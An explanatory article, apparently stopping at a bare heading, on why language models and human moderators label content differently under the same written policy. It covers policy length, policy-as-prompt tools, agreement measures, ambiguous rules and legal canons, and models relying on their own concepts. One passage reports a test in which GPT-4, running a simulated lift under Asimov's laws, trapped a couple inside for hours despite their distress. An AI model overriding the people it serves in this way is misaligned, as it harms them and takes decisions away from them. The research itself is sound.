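# Why AI models and human reviewers apply the same written policy differently

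## What it means for people and models to apply the same policy

A written policy is a text that a reader can use to work out which decision or label a case should get. Social media platforms write policies to set what users may post. Social scientists write codebooks and annotation guidelines so that different people will label the same documents in the same way. AI developers have begun to publish model specifications, which state how their models should behave. Until recently, only people could apply such texts directly. Large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can follow instructions in ordinary prose, can now apply them too. When an organisation gives the same document to a trained person and a model, their decisions often differ.

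A reviewer is a person trained to apply a written policy to individual cases. A policy label is the outcome that a reviewer or a model assigns, such as "hate speech" or "no violation". Content moderation, the work of deciding which posts break a platform's rules, shows most fully how reviewers and models work, because platforms do it on an enormous scale and several of them publicly describe their procedures.

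### What the text contains

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) divides a moderation policy into three parts. Label descriptions state what a platform wants to find, usually in a sentence each. On Bluesky, a social network with publicly accessible data, the label "rude" covers impolite content, including crude language, "without constructive purpose". The rationale explains why the platform moderates, under principles such as "Safety First" and "Respect Others". Detailed rules define the scope of each label. The rationale and the detailed rules are longer than the label descriptions, and both contain exceptions. For example, Bluesky's guidelines bar graphic violence shared to shock or intimidate, but they exempt professional combat sports and violence in clearly fictional settings. Many policies also include worked examples, which are short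 sample posts with the correct label attached.

The same researchers counted the words in each part for four platforms.

| Part of the policy | Bluesky | X | TikTok | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label descriptions | 242 | 423 | 2,810 | 1,854 |
| Rationale | 1,574 | 2,668 | 1,993 | 3,156 |
| Detailed rules | 1,198 | 6,321 | 5,840 | 21,288 |
| Total | 3,014 | 9,412 | 10,643 | 26,298 |

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a policy almost nine times as long as Bluesky's, and detailed rules account for 81% of it. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about an hour and 45 minutes to read the whole policy once.

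The Bluesky figure needs a caveat because Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, and Majumdar and colleagues had to reconstruct the detailed part. They took the documentation of Hive, a commercial image-recognition service that Bluesky relies on for its automatic labels, had a language model turn it into policy points, and added some phrases from Bluesky's transparency report. Bluesky's moderators are probably not working from those 3,014 words. Outside researchers who want to give a model "the same policy" as the reviewers often face this problem, since they can only copy what the platform has published.

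### How reviewers learn to apply it

Human reviewers rely on training and software as well as the written policy. According to Meta's *How review teams are trained*, the company's reviewers spend at least 80 hours with a live instructor and then practise on a replica of the review system. Each then gets a report showing where their decisions match the policy and where they need more practice. They continue to receive coaching, refresher sessions and policy updates for as long as they do the job. The review software lets them search the policy and the training materials, highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations for the region in question, and shows the definitions of certain words on demand. Facebook's earlier *Hard Questions* (2018) describes similar practice sessions and coaching. According to Microsoft's *Reviewer training*, Microsoft's reviewers also learn the reasons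 behind the rules.

Calibration means bringing reviewers' decisions into line with one another, and it depends on checking those decisions. In 2018 Facebook told reporters that it audited a sample of decisions every week and also audited the auditors, IBTimes India reported. Meta still audits samples regularly, according to its *Helping reviewers make the right calls*, to confirm that reviewers apply the policy consistently and to find gaps in the policy itself.

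The drive for consistency also shapes how policy teams write. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a small labelling model of the same name, explains why. Specialists on a policy team can weigh an odd case against the platform's wider aims, but they are slow, so they see only a tiny fraction of cases. Frontline reviewers, and the software that imitates them, make nearly all the other decisions. With hundreds or thousands of people deciding, giving each of them discretion would produce unpredictable results. Policy teams therefore write frontline rules as "black and white codes" that leave as little as possible to judgment, add clauses as new edge cases come up, and include instructions on when to pass a case up to specialists. Much of the length of Meta's text presumably comes from this process.

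A frontline policy would suit a machine almost ideally if that description were complete, but Meta's own account is more cautious. Meta says that although two reviewers should in theory always make the same decision, their judgments vary where the policy is not prescriptive enough. Meta's *How review teams work* adds that the company routes posts to teams with the right language and subject knowledge, and sometimes gives extra context, for instance about a slur that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, go further and treat moderation as a practice of governance, in which moderators discuss edge cases, users appeal, and the meaning of a rule changes with the community. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the frontline of a large commercial platform, while the deliberation that Neumann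 and colleagues describe is easiest to find among specialists and in volunteer-run communities.

### From trained classifiers to policy-as-prompt

Software has long moderated content alongside people, but for most of that time it did not use the policy text. The earliest tools were keyword filters and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. Trained classifiers came next. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process: policy specialists write guidelines, annotators use them to label thousands of posts, and engineers train a model on those posts until its outputs match the annotators' labels. The classifier learns the policy only from those labelled posts. If annotators misread a rule, their mistake enters the training data, although a large volume of labels smooths out individual slips. If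 the platform changes a rule, the old labels become outdated, and relabelling the posts is often impractical.

Bluesky's automatic image labels are only loosely connected to the text of its policy. Hive's image classifier scores each image on 128 classes of content, and Bluesky's software converts the scores into labels by fixed thresholds. The software applies the label "self-harm" only to images that score 0.96 or more on the self-harm class, so it misses an image that scores 0.95 even if a person would easily recognize it as self-harm.

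Under policy-as-prompt, an organisation gives a language model the policy text as its instructions instead of training a classifier on labelled cases. The model receives the policy with a post and returns a label. The organisation changes a rule by editing the text.

OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models released in October 2025, to classify content under a written policy. The models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), they take a policy the developer chooses and the content to classify, and return a conclusion with the reasoning that led to it. OpenAI contrasts this with a traditional classifier, which isn't given the policy and has to infer it from what the "unsafe" examples have in common. A video game forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and have the models apply it the same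 day.

The gpt-oss-safeguard models are an open version of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI began building that tool by reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding the model when its label matched the judgment of human experts. So even a model designed to work from whatever text it receives has learned partly from human judgments how to get from a rule to a label. In one internal OpenAI test, a model scored only if it matched the reference labels under all of several policies at once. The gpt-oss-safeguard models beat gpt-5-thinking, the company's much larger general model, on that test, but gpt-5-thinking did slightly better on ToxicChat, a public set of user queries to a chatbot. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy, and that the reasoning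 is slow and expensive.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that a policy written for the model have four sections: an instruction on what to do and how to answer, definitions, criteria that separate violating from permitted content, and four to six short examples close to the boundary. It also advises policy writers to avoid "generally" and "usually", state which rule wins in a conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person. The same advice would suit a manual for frontline reviewers. In March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made teen safety policies in the form of prompts, as described in its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), so in this case the version for the model came first.

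Large platforms have since moved in this direction. In March 2026 Meta (2026) said it would deploy more advanced AI systems for content enforcement over the next few years. Language models had already replaced roughly half of its human moderation requests, and Meta planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that, under Meta's plan, human experts will still write the policies, train and evaluate the models and make the most complex decisions, such as final appeals over disabled accounts. Some employees have complained to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance and take down posts that should stay up, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content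 Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

### The same words in different surroundings

When a reviewer and a model "apply the same policy", they share a text, and sometimes only approximately. Palla and colleagues point out that someone has to translate the policy into a prompt, which becomes a separate document, and that small changes of format, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, can alter a model's decisions. Early testing of gpt-oss-safeguard suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best (a token is a word or a piece of one), with reasonable results up to about 10,000. Meta's policy has more than 25,000 words, so a platform that followed this advice would have to give its model a shortened version.

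Even if a reviewer and a model are given identical policy text, the reviewer also has two weeks or more of training, a record of corrected mistakes, memories of how similar posts were decided, and colleagues to ask. Any of these can settle a case the text doesn't cover. A model has none of them in the simplest form of policy-as-prompt.

Before a model sees the policy, it has been through pretraining, where it learns from web text which words go with which others. A term like "harassment" therefore already has many associations for the model, and these may not match the policy's definition. Most commercial models have also gone through safety training, in which the developer teaches them what to treat as harmful. The policy may not be the model's only instruction, either. Neumann and colleagues describe a "prompt stack" in which the model developer's instructions rank above those of the platform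 using the model, so a platform can write what looks like a hard rule without controlling the instructions that rank above it.

Training of this kind can make a large difference even when the policy text stays the same. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's full policy to Llama Guard 4, a safety model that Meta trained on its own fixed list of harms, and to the general-purpose model Meta built it from. In a set of posts from verified organisations that human annotators had all judged safe, Llama Guard flagged 4.5% of posts and the general-purpose model flagged 2.0%. Llama Guard was also worse at finding real violations among randomly chosen posts.

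The two kinds of background overlap somewhat. The Decoder reports that Meta trains its moderation models on past decisions by human reviewers, which would pass on some of what reviewers know beyond the text. People and models can also be given different information about the same case. Whether a remark is bullying often depends on the relationship between two people, so Meta sends such posts to specialist teams. Majumdar and colleagues showed their models each post without the surrounding conversation. If a reviewer could see the thread and a model could not, comparing their decisions would give little evidence of how either applied the rules.

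### How to measure whether they agree

If a reviewer and a model each flag 30 of the same 1,000 posts as violations, and 15 posts are on both lists, then each has flagged 15 posts that the other did not. Neither flagged the remaining 955.

Agreement is the share of cases on which two labellers give the same label. Here it is (15 + 955) / 1,000, or 97.0%. A model that flagged nothing would also have scored 97.0%, because it would have matched the reviewer on the 970 posts the reviewer did not flag.

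Chance-corrected agreement deals with this by asking how often the two would coincide if each had flagged posts at random at their actual rates. Both flag 3%, so by luck they would both flag 0.03 × 0.03 of the posts and both pass 0.97 × 0.97 of them, which adds up to 94.18%. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two labellers, is the agreement achieved beyond that level divided by the most that was achievable:

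kappa = (0.9700 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement chance would produce. A model that flags nothing gets 0. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two labellers, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels.

F1 measures a model against a reference label, which researchers treat as correct and which is usually a majority vote or an expert's decision. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's flags that are correct, and recall, the share of true violations that the model flags. If the model and a reviewer each flag 30 items, 15 of them in common, then with the reviewer as the reference, precision and recall are both 15/30 and F1 is 0.50. F1 is the same with the model as the reference, so it doesn't show that the reviewer was right.

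These numbers depend heavily on how common violations are. If the reviewer and the model had each flagged 500 of the 1,000 posts, with 485 in common, they would again have differed on 30 posts and agreed on 97.0%, but kappa would be 0.94 and F1 0.97. The low rate is the realistic one, since Majumdar and colleagues found violations in only 2.7% of randomly chosen Bluesky posts. Their best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 on those posts. In 1,000 posts, that would mean finding about 18 of the 27 violations and wrongly flagging about 15 other posts. The same model scored 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, the large majority of which were violations. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of violations.

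A score is also hard to interpret without knowing who supplied the reference labels. In this benchmark, two of the researchers wrote a shared codebook during a pilot round and then labelled every post, reaching a kappa of 0.81. A third settled most of their disagreements. The scores therefore measure how closely models match careful researchers who were not trained moderators. Meta says its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers. Infobae found no independent check of this claim and no account of what Meta's internal tests counted as a mistake, so it is unclear whose decisions served as the standard.

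None of these measures can show why the reviewer and the model disagreed on 30 posts. One explanation is that the written rules support more than one decision on a post, and the reviewer and the model each reach a different one. Another is that the model labels posts by what "hate speech" or "harassment" usually means, even where the policy defines the term differently. The third is that the written rules were never the whole policy, because reviewers also apply standards from their training, past decisions and colleagues that were missing from the text the model received.

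## The view that the text leaves cases open

The first explanation attributes the disagreement to policy ambiguity, meaning that the rules support more than one decision on some cases. A reader could then derive either the reviewer's decision or the model's from the written rules, so replacing one reader with a better one would not remove the disagreement.

### The argument from shared splits

The argument starts from the observation that competent readers of the same text disagree, and tend to disagree about the same cases. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, which replicated 14 political science studies with people and models using identical codebooks.

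The next premise is that faults with unrelated causes should produce mistakes on different cases. A tired reviewer makes mistakes late in a shift, a reviewer with weak Spanish makes them on Spanish posts, and a model that handles sarcasm badly makes them on sarcastic ones. If several people and several models all disagree about the same 40 posts and almost no others, separate faults in each reader are an unlikely cause.

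The readers do have the policy in common, so on this view the policy fails to settle those 40 posts. If that is right, redrafting the policy to settle them should shrink the splits for both people and models.

Careless readers also disagree, so disagreement alone does not show that a text leaves a case open. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), a study of people labelling political text in Setswana, shows how disagreement caused by carelessness can look different in the data from disagreement over unclear cases. In every batch, annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels, which the study attributes to indirect criticism that sits between a factual statement and an opinion. In the later batches, agreement fell because annotators had begun labelling on autopilot and working at different times, and confusion rose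 across all pairs of labels. Disagreement concentrated on one pair of labels is better evidence of an open question than disagreement spread across all of them.

The weakest step in the argument is treating the policy as the common factor, since the readers also share the post. A sarcastic remark may be impossible to interpret without knowing the speaker, however well the rule is drafted. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) distinguishes underspecified guidelines, which clearer instructions can fix, from ambiguity in the item itself. A defender of the view can answer that a policy may include an instruction for items that reviewers cannot interpret, such as "if you cannot tell whether the remark is serious, leave it up", and that a policy without one has a gap. This answer works for platforms, which only need a decision, but less well for a researcher who wants to know what the remark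 meant.

### Conflict, silence and vague terms

A policy can leave a case open in at least three ways, and each needs a different repair.

Two rules in a policy may conflict. Suppose a neighbourhood forum removes posts that reveal a private person's address and protects posts that warn of immediate danger. A member writes that there is a gas leak at the Hendersons' house and gives the street and number. Both rules apply, and they require opposite decisions. The policy's writers can fix this by stating which rule takes priority.

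A policy may also fail to address a case. A marketplace forbids members to sell prescription medicine, and someone offers to give away leftover antibiotics. One reader concludes that a gift is not a sale and leaves the post up. Another concludes that the rule exists to keep medicine away from people without a prescription, and removes it. Here the policy's writer has to add a clause about gifts.

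Finally, a term may have several reasonable readings. For example, a parenting forum bans "graphic" descriptions of injury, and a mother describes her caesarean stitches in some detail. Readers can reasonably differ on whether her description is graphic. A definition or a few worked examples would help.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, found the first two defects in the lists of principles that guide AI training. When a person or model chooses the better of two chatbot responses, the principles sometimes conflict and sometimes favour neither response. In one example, a user asks a chatbot why they feel tired and cannot concentrate. The principle of being accurate favours mentioning depression, diabetes or a brain tumour, while the principle of reducing the user's anxiety favours leaving them out.

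Real policies contain mixtures of these defects. Majumdar and colleagues compared the rules that two models, gemma4 and qwen3.5, cited for their decisions under Bluesky's policy. On posts that gemma4 labelled "rude" and qwen3.5 labelled safe, gemma4 more often cited the definition of "rude" and qwen3.5 more often cited the exceptions to it. The policy contains both, but each model tended to take the same side from post to post, so the disagreement came partly from the models, even if the policy allowed both decisions.

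### What courts have and AI training lacks

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers have adopted law-like rules without the means that legal systems use to control ambiguity in them.

Their main example is Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Developers write a list of principles. A model criticises and revises responses using a randomly chosen principle, and a model then picks the better of two responses using another. Developers use those choices to train the final model. He, Nadeem and colleagues compare writing the principles to legislation, judging the responses to adjudication, and training on the judgments to enforcement. Ambiguity from the writing or the judging passes into the trained model.

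American law has tools for reducing ambiguity both when rules are written and when they are applied. Agencies turn vague statutes into detailed regulations, legislatures amend the statutes themselves, and courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide behaviour. Drafting records give later readers some evidence of what lawmakers meant. When judges apply a law, federal statutes outrank state ones and past rulings bind later courts. Judges also use canons of interpretation, rules of thumb for reading a text. Under one canon, for instance, a list of items excludes whatever the drafters left off it.

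Some of Constitutional AI's principles ask for the response that is "most acceptable", and it keeps no drafting record that could clarify them. It also has no step that checks whether the chosen principle is relevant to the conversation. To show how much then depends on the reader, researchers gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. When the model was told that a deadly virus was spreading outside, it shut a couple in the lift to protect them and kept the doors closed even after 16 simulated hours of shouting and crying.

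He, Nadeem and colleagues do not treat all ambiguity as bad drafting, because a broad standard can adapt to situations its writers did not foresee. But they think this flexibility is risky without institutions that can correct a bad reading. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) still found no robust tools of this kind in general use, although developers' specifications had grown longer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests borrowing precedent. People would approve decisions on edge cases, and those decisions would settle what a principle means in such cases.

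### Giving every reader the same canon

The researchers tested two of the legal remedies on models. They rewrote 56 of Anthropic's published principles as rules of the form "Your response must…" and took 5,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. Five open-weight models then judged, yes or no, whether each response complied with a rule.

Their measure of disagreement is Shannon entropy. If a share p of the judges answer yes, the entropy of that case is

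H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A unanimous vote gives a score of 0 and an even split gives 1. With five judges, a four-to-one vote gives 0.72 and a three-to-two vote gives 0.97. A rule's score is the average over all cases.

When judges had no guidance on interpretation, at least one dissented in more than half of the cases for 20 of the 56 rules. Dissent was most frequent, at 94% of cases, for a rule that a response must "clearly recognize" a right to universal equality and fair treatment. The rule doesn't specify what a response about, say, spreadsheet formulas has to do to comply, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

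The researchers then repeated the test on the five rules with the most disagreement, giving all five judges the same canon each time. They tried 12 canons, adapted from *Reading Law*, a manual by the judge Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner. The "narrow" canon was to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose. The "broad" one was to serve the purpose, even if that meant departing somewhat from the literal text. The other ten were more specific, such as reading every word as adding something or treating a list as complete.

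| The response must… | Entropy with no canon | Lowest with a canon | Highest with a canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise universal equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

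Canons usually helped, but no single one worked best on every rule. Treating lists as complete reduced disagreement most on the equality and human-control rules, but not at all on the rule about caution. Some canons also created disagreement on cases where the judges had been unanimous. When that added disagreement is counted, only one of the 12 canons reduced disagreement overall on the rule about humanity's benefit. Much disagreement remained even at the best settings. The average score of 0.40 is what five judges would get if they split four to one on 55% of the cases and agreed on the rest.

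### Rewriting the rule

The second remedy changes only the text. To simulate 12 reasonable readers, Qwen2.5-32B judged each response once under each of 12 canons. A smaller model then rewrote the five rules on which the simulated readers disagreed most.

He, Nadeem and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In the simpler one, the rewriting model saw three hard cases, wrote ten new versions of the rule, and kept the one with the lowest entropy, repeating the process until entropy stopped falling. In the second, they trained the rewriting model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the 12 readings converged and when the new wording stayed close to the old. The second method produced the best rewrites, which scored as follows on the 5,000 test conversations not used in the rewriting.

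| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
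| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These small edits produced large reductions. Three of the five edits turn a duty into a prohibition. A response about spreadsheets does nothing to oppose torture, but it plainly doesn't promote it, so the new wording settles all the cases to which the old rule barely applied. This fixes a gap in the old rule, but the new wording also requires less.

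Seven people checked whether the rewrites had kept the original meaning, scoring each from −1 for a significant change to 1 for none. Most of them accepted all five rewrites in the table, and the rule on torture had the lowest average score, 0.43. The simpler method did badly on this check. One of its rewrites replaced the duty to minimise long-term risks for humanity with a duty to include an original, safety-promoting song or rhyme. Twelve readers can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, so low entropy alone doesn't show that a rule is good.

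The experiment also does not show that other models, or people, would agree more under the new wording, because the model that scored the final rules on new conversations was the same one that had guided the rewriting.

### Readers who share a mistake

The main objection to the argument from shared splits is that its readers may not be independent. Language models learn from much the same web text and may pick up the same mistakes from it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the wrong options. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian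 Law?* (2026) found that models that failed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Agreement among models is poor evidence that a text is clear, because models can lean the same way. All five judges in the canon experiment leaned towards broad readings when they had no instruction. Five such models might all remove the post offering free antibiotics, and their agreement would hide the fact that the marketplace has no rule about gifts.

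Disagreement alone doesn't prove that a text is unclear either. On the Colombian questions, which had an answer key, the best model got 90.5% right and at least one model was right on 98.4%, so the models disagreed on at least 7.9% of the questions even though those questions had a correct answer. Many readers, including humans, may likewise misapply a rule with an exception inside an exception, even if it has only one correct application.

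The defender replies that these two problems do different amounts of damage. A mistake that all the readers share produces false agreement, which hides open cases and makes a count of splits too low without creating any splits. Difficult but settled cases can cause splits, so a split is only a reason to look at the case. For example, in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treat strong disagreement among models as a possible sign of an ambiguity, a missing rule or a difficult boundary, and then ask experts about those cases. To establish ambiguity, someone has to derive each of the competing decisions from the text.

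This reply seems right, but it limits the argument. The inference is strongest where people as well as models disagree and each side can cite a rule. It is weak where the only evidence is disagreement among models. The 2025 stress tests of model specifications, which compare different models' responses to hard cases, have the same weakness.

### What the view predicts

If the text is the main cause, models and reviewers should disagree on the same cases that reviewers disagree on among themselves, and those cases should involve a conflict, a gap or a vague term in the policy. Where the policy supports only one decision, capable reviewers and models should nearly always reach it. A model that repeatedly departs from a clear rule that reviewers all apply the same way would count against this view. A model that is consistently stricter than the reviewers would also count against it, because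 a text that leaves cases open gives no reason for the differences to run in one direction.

Clearer wording should bring people and models closer together, but each clarification should mainly reduce disagreements caused by the problem it fixes. For example, stating which rule takes priority should reduce disagreement where rules conflict but do little where a term is vague. If a clarification helped reviewers but didn't change how capable models applied the policy, the problem would be in the models.

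On this view, some disagreement can remain even after a policy is clarified. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that adding rules cannot settle every case, since a reader must still decide which rule takes priority in a new conflict and what to do when none applies. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers used about 50 trial items to find and fix unclear guidelines before the real labelling began, but the five annotators assigned to each item still disagreed on some boundary cases.

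The view explains other disagreements less well. Buyl and colleagues found that annotators often chose one response even when every relevant principle favoured the other. Clearer drafting would do little to prevent such disagreements, because the text had already settled the case.

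## The view that models put their own concepts in place of the written ones

Another explanation for the divergence is that models go by a term's usual meaning even when the policy defines it differently. This would account for cases that the policy settles but a model still decides otherwise, which a gap in the rules cannot explain.

### Two concepts under one name

The view relies on a distinction between a background concept, which is the broad set of meanings that people associate with a term, and a systematized concept, which is the specific formulation that a researcher adopts for one study. The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier drew this distinction in 2001, and Nakamura and colleagues apply it to text annotation.

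Most people have a background concept of a protest, for example, but *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) shows that codebooks turn it into different systematized concepts. The codebook of ACLED, a dataset on conflict and protest, requires at least three participants and excludes labour strikes and events with violent participants. CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, treats strikes and riots as kinds of protest. Neither codebook is wrong, so the correct label for a report of young people smashing shop windows depends on which one is being used.

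Halterman and Keith use the distinction to separate errors caused by an incomplete codebook from errors in applying a complete one. As a practical test of completeness, they suggest that two experts working independently with only the codebook should agree almost perfectly. This test supports the strongest argument that the model is at fault. If experts who have only the text agree on a label, the text determines the label, and a model that reaches a different one has misapplied the text. The argument covers only tasks where each document has one right label under a fully specified codebook, a limit that Halterman and Keith accept.

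A model that puts its own concept in place of the written one can still score well, because the two usually lead to the same label. In ordinary English, a crowd that attacks the police is rioting. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) reproduces a different definition from the codebook for BFRS, a dataset on political violence in Pakistan. There, a riot is a violent clash between sizeable groups, or an informal crowd that turns violent, but neither side can be a state force. The definition makes an exception for repeated clashes around one event. In one of the codebook's examples, a mob beats police officers who have raided a gambling den, and the correct label is "violent political demonstration".

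Suppose 1,000 news reports include 100 riots in the everyday sense, and the codebook excludes ten of them because the crowd was fighting the police. A model that ignores the definition and labels all 100 "riot" agrees with the reference labels on 99% of the reports and has an F1 of 0.95, but it gets all ten excluded cases wrong. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) argues more generally that agreement with human coders cannot show whether a model tested the text against the definition or relied on a feature that usually accompanies the concept.

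Pita also describes a case in which the error was easier to see. Researchers gave four language models 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, along with 19 codes devised by trained sociologists. The best model reached an average F1 of only 0.41, and the errors on ten codes varied with the interviewee's characteristics. A classifier trained on the sociologists' labels had this problem with only one code. The interviews were therefore not too difficult to code, but the classifier had learned from the sociologists' decisions, which may have reflected standards that the written scheme left out.

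### Where a model's own concept could come from

One proposed source is the label's name. The word "riot" appears in the prompt beside its definition, and the model has to write the same word as its answer, so whatever it associates with riots can influence the decision. Halterman and Keith found that Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, labelled a sentence supporting education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook's entry for welfare excluded education. The model also labelled a news report "rally" when the report's first sentence used that word but the event met the definition of a demonstration. Experiments in which names conflict with definitions also suggest that names influence decisions. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reassigned definitions to other labels and found that models rarely followed the reassigned definitions.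 *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) found that small models lost accuracy when a name contradicted its definition.

Definitions in a model's training data may also lead it to misapply a written policy. That data probably includes many definitions of hate speech from platform policies, academic papers and laws. Suppose a forum's policy protects people from attacks on their race, religion or disability and deliberately leaves out age. The policy looks much like others that include age, so a model might fill in the missing category and remove a post mocking pensioners. Replacing the name "hate speech" with a neutral code wouldn't prevent this, because the definition would still resemble the familiar ones. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) lists "decision stickiness" among the problems that arise when researchers try to steer a model away from its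 prior knowledge. But the same study found that models confidently apply incorrect definitions when given them, so prior knowledge does not always override the written definition.

Safety training may also contribute, because a chat model might apply the general threshold for harm it learned there even when the written policy permits more. Llama Guard's extra false flags in Majumdar and colleagues' test are only indirect evidence of this, because Meta trained that model specifically to detect harms. A direct test would have the same chat model label the same posts under a permissive policy before and after its safety training. Excessive strictness from safety training cannot explain every error, however. When Chakrabarti and colleagues tested harassment policies, GPT-4o, a safety-trained chat model from OpenAI, found only 17% of the violations.

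### Training on contradictory policies

If the fault lies in the model, the remedy is to change its training rather than the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues tried this with CoPE, which they released in December 2025. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, to read a policy and a post and answer 0 or 1.

Each training item has a policy, a post and the post's correct label under that policy. The same post appears with several policies that require opposite labels. For instance, a broad hate speech policy might ban subtle slights against many groups, while a narrow one bans only violent threats against a few. A belittling remark about a minority violates the broad policy but not the narrow one. A model with a fixed idea of hate speech will get one of those labels wrong, so a model has to use the policy to get both right. The researchers call this contradictory example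 training.

The method needs unambiguous policies, because under a vague rule such as "prohibit offensive content about protected groups", a model could succeed by relying on its general sense of what is offensive. The team therefore wrote detailed policies in seven areas, including hate speech, harassment and self-harm. In each area they began with a moderately strict policy and wrote four more, ranging from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also made three to five variants of each policy by removing single definitions or categories, such as one protected group, without rewording the rest.

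They produced the labels with a procedure they call binocular labeling. A person drafts a policy, and Claude 3 Opus rewrites it in different words with the same meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels the same posts under both versions. People review only the posts where the two labels differ and decide which label is more faithful to the policy. They also use these mismatches to find unclear passages and revise the draft. The team repeats the cycle until the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeds 0.9, and human labellers then correct the remaining discrepancies.

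This saves a lot of work, but it can miss mistakes that GPT-4 makes under both wordings. If GPT-4 applies its own idea of harassment to both the draft and the paraphrase, the labels match and nobody checks them. The variants have the same weakness. After removing a group from the protected list, the team reviewed the posts whose labels had changed. If SafetyKit wrongly kept flagging attacks on that group, those labels would not have changed, and the errors would have stayed in the training data. CoPE may therefore have learned some of GPT-4's concepts, even though the method was designed to stop models from relying on their own concepts.

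The team tested CoPE on posts and policy variants that were not in its training data. The table shows its F1 scores beside those of GPT-4o and two safety models trained on fixed lists of harms, Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard 3. A dash means the researchers reported no score.

| Test set | CoPE | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (internal) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
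| Hate speech (Ethos, public) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Toxic speech (internal) | 0.90 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Sexual content (internal) | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Self-harm (internal) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Harassment (internal) | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.52 | – |

The two hate speech rows show that a model can do well with a fixed concept. On Ethos, a public benchmark, the two models with fixed lists came within 0.02 of CoPE and GPT-4o, but they fell well behind on the internal set, where the correct label depends on which policy applies.

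CoPE's lead calls for some caution, for several reasons. The researchers' own labelling process produced five of the six test sets as well as CoPE's training data, and on the one outside set CoPE only tied with GPT-4o. The tests covered only US English. The two lead authors, Samidh Chakrabarti and David Willner, work at Zentropi, a company that builds a content-labelling product, and OpenAI and SafetyKit gave the project in-kind support.

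The baselines also don't include a Gemma model trained on the same posts under a single policy, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the contradictions. Mishra and colleagues give some reason to think the contradictions matter. They found that ordinary fine-tuning on human labels made two older models more likely to keep a dataset's original labels after the definitions were reassigned, and did not reliably make them follow the new definitions.

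### Whether reviewers do the same

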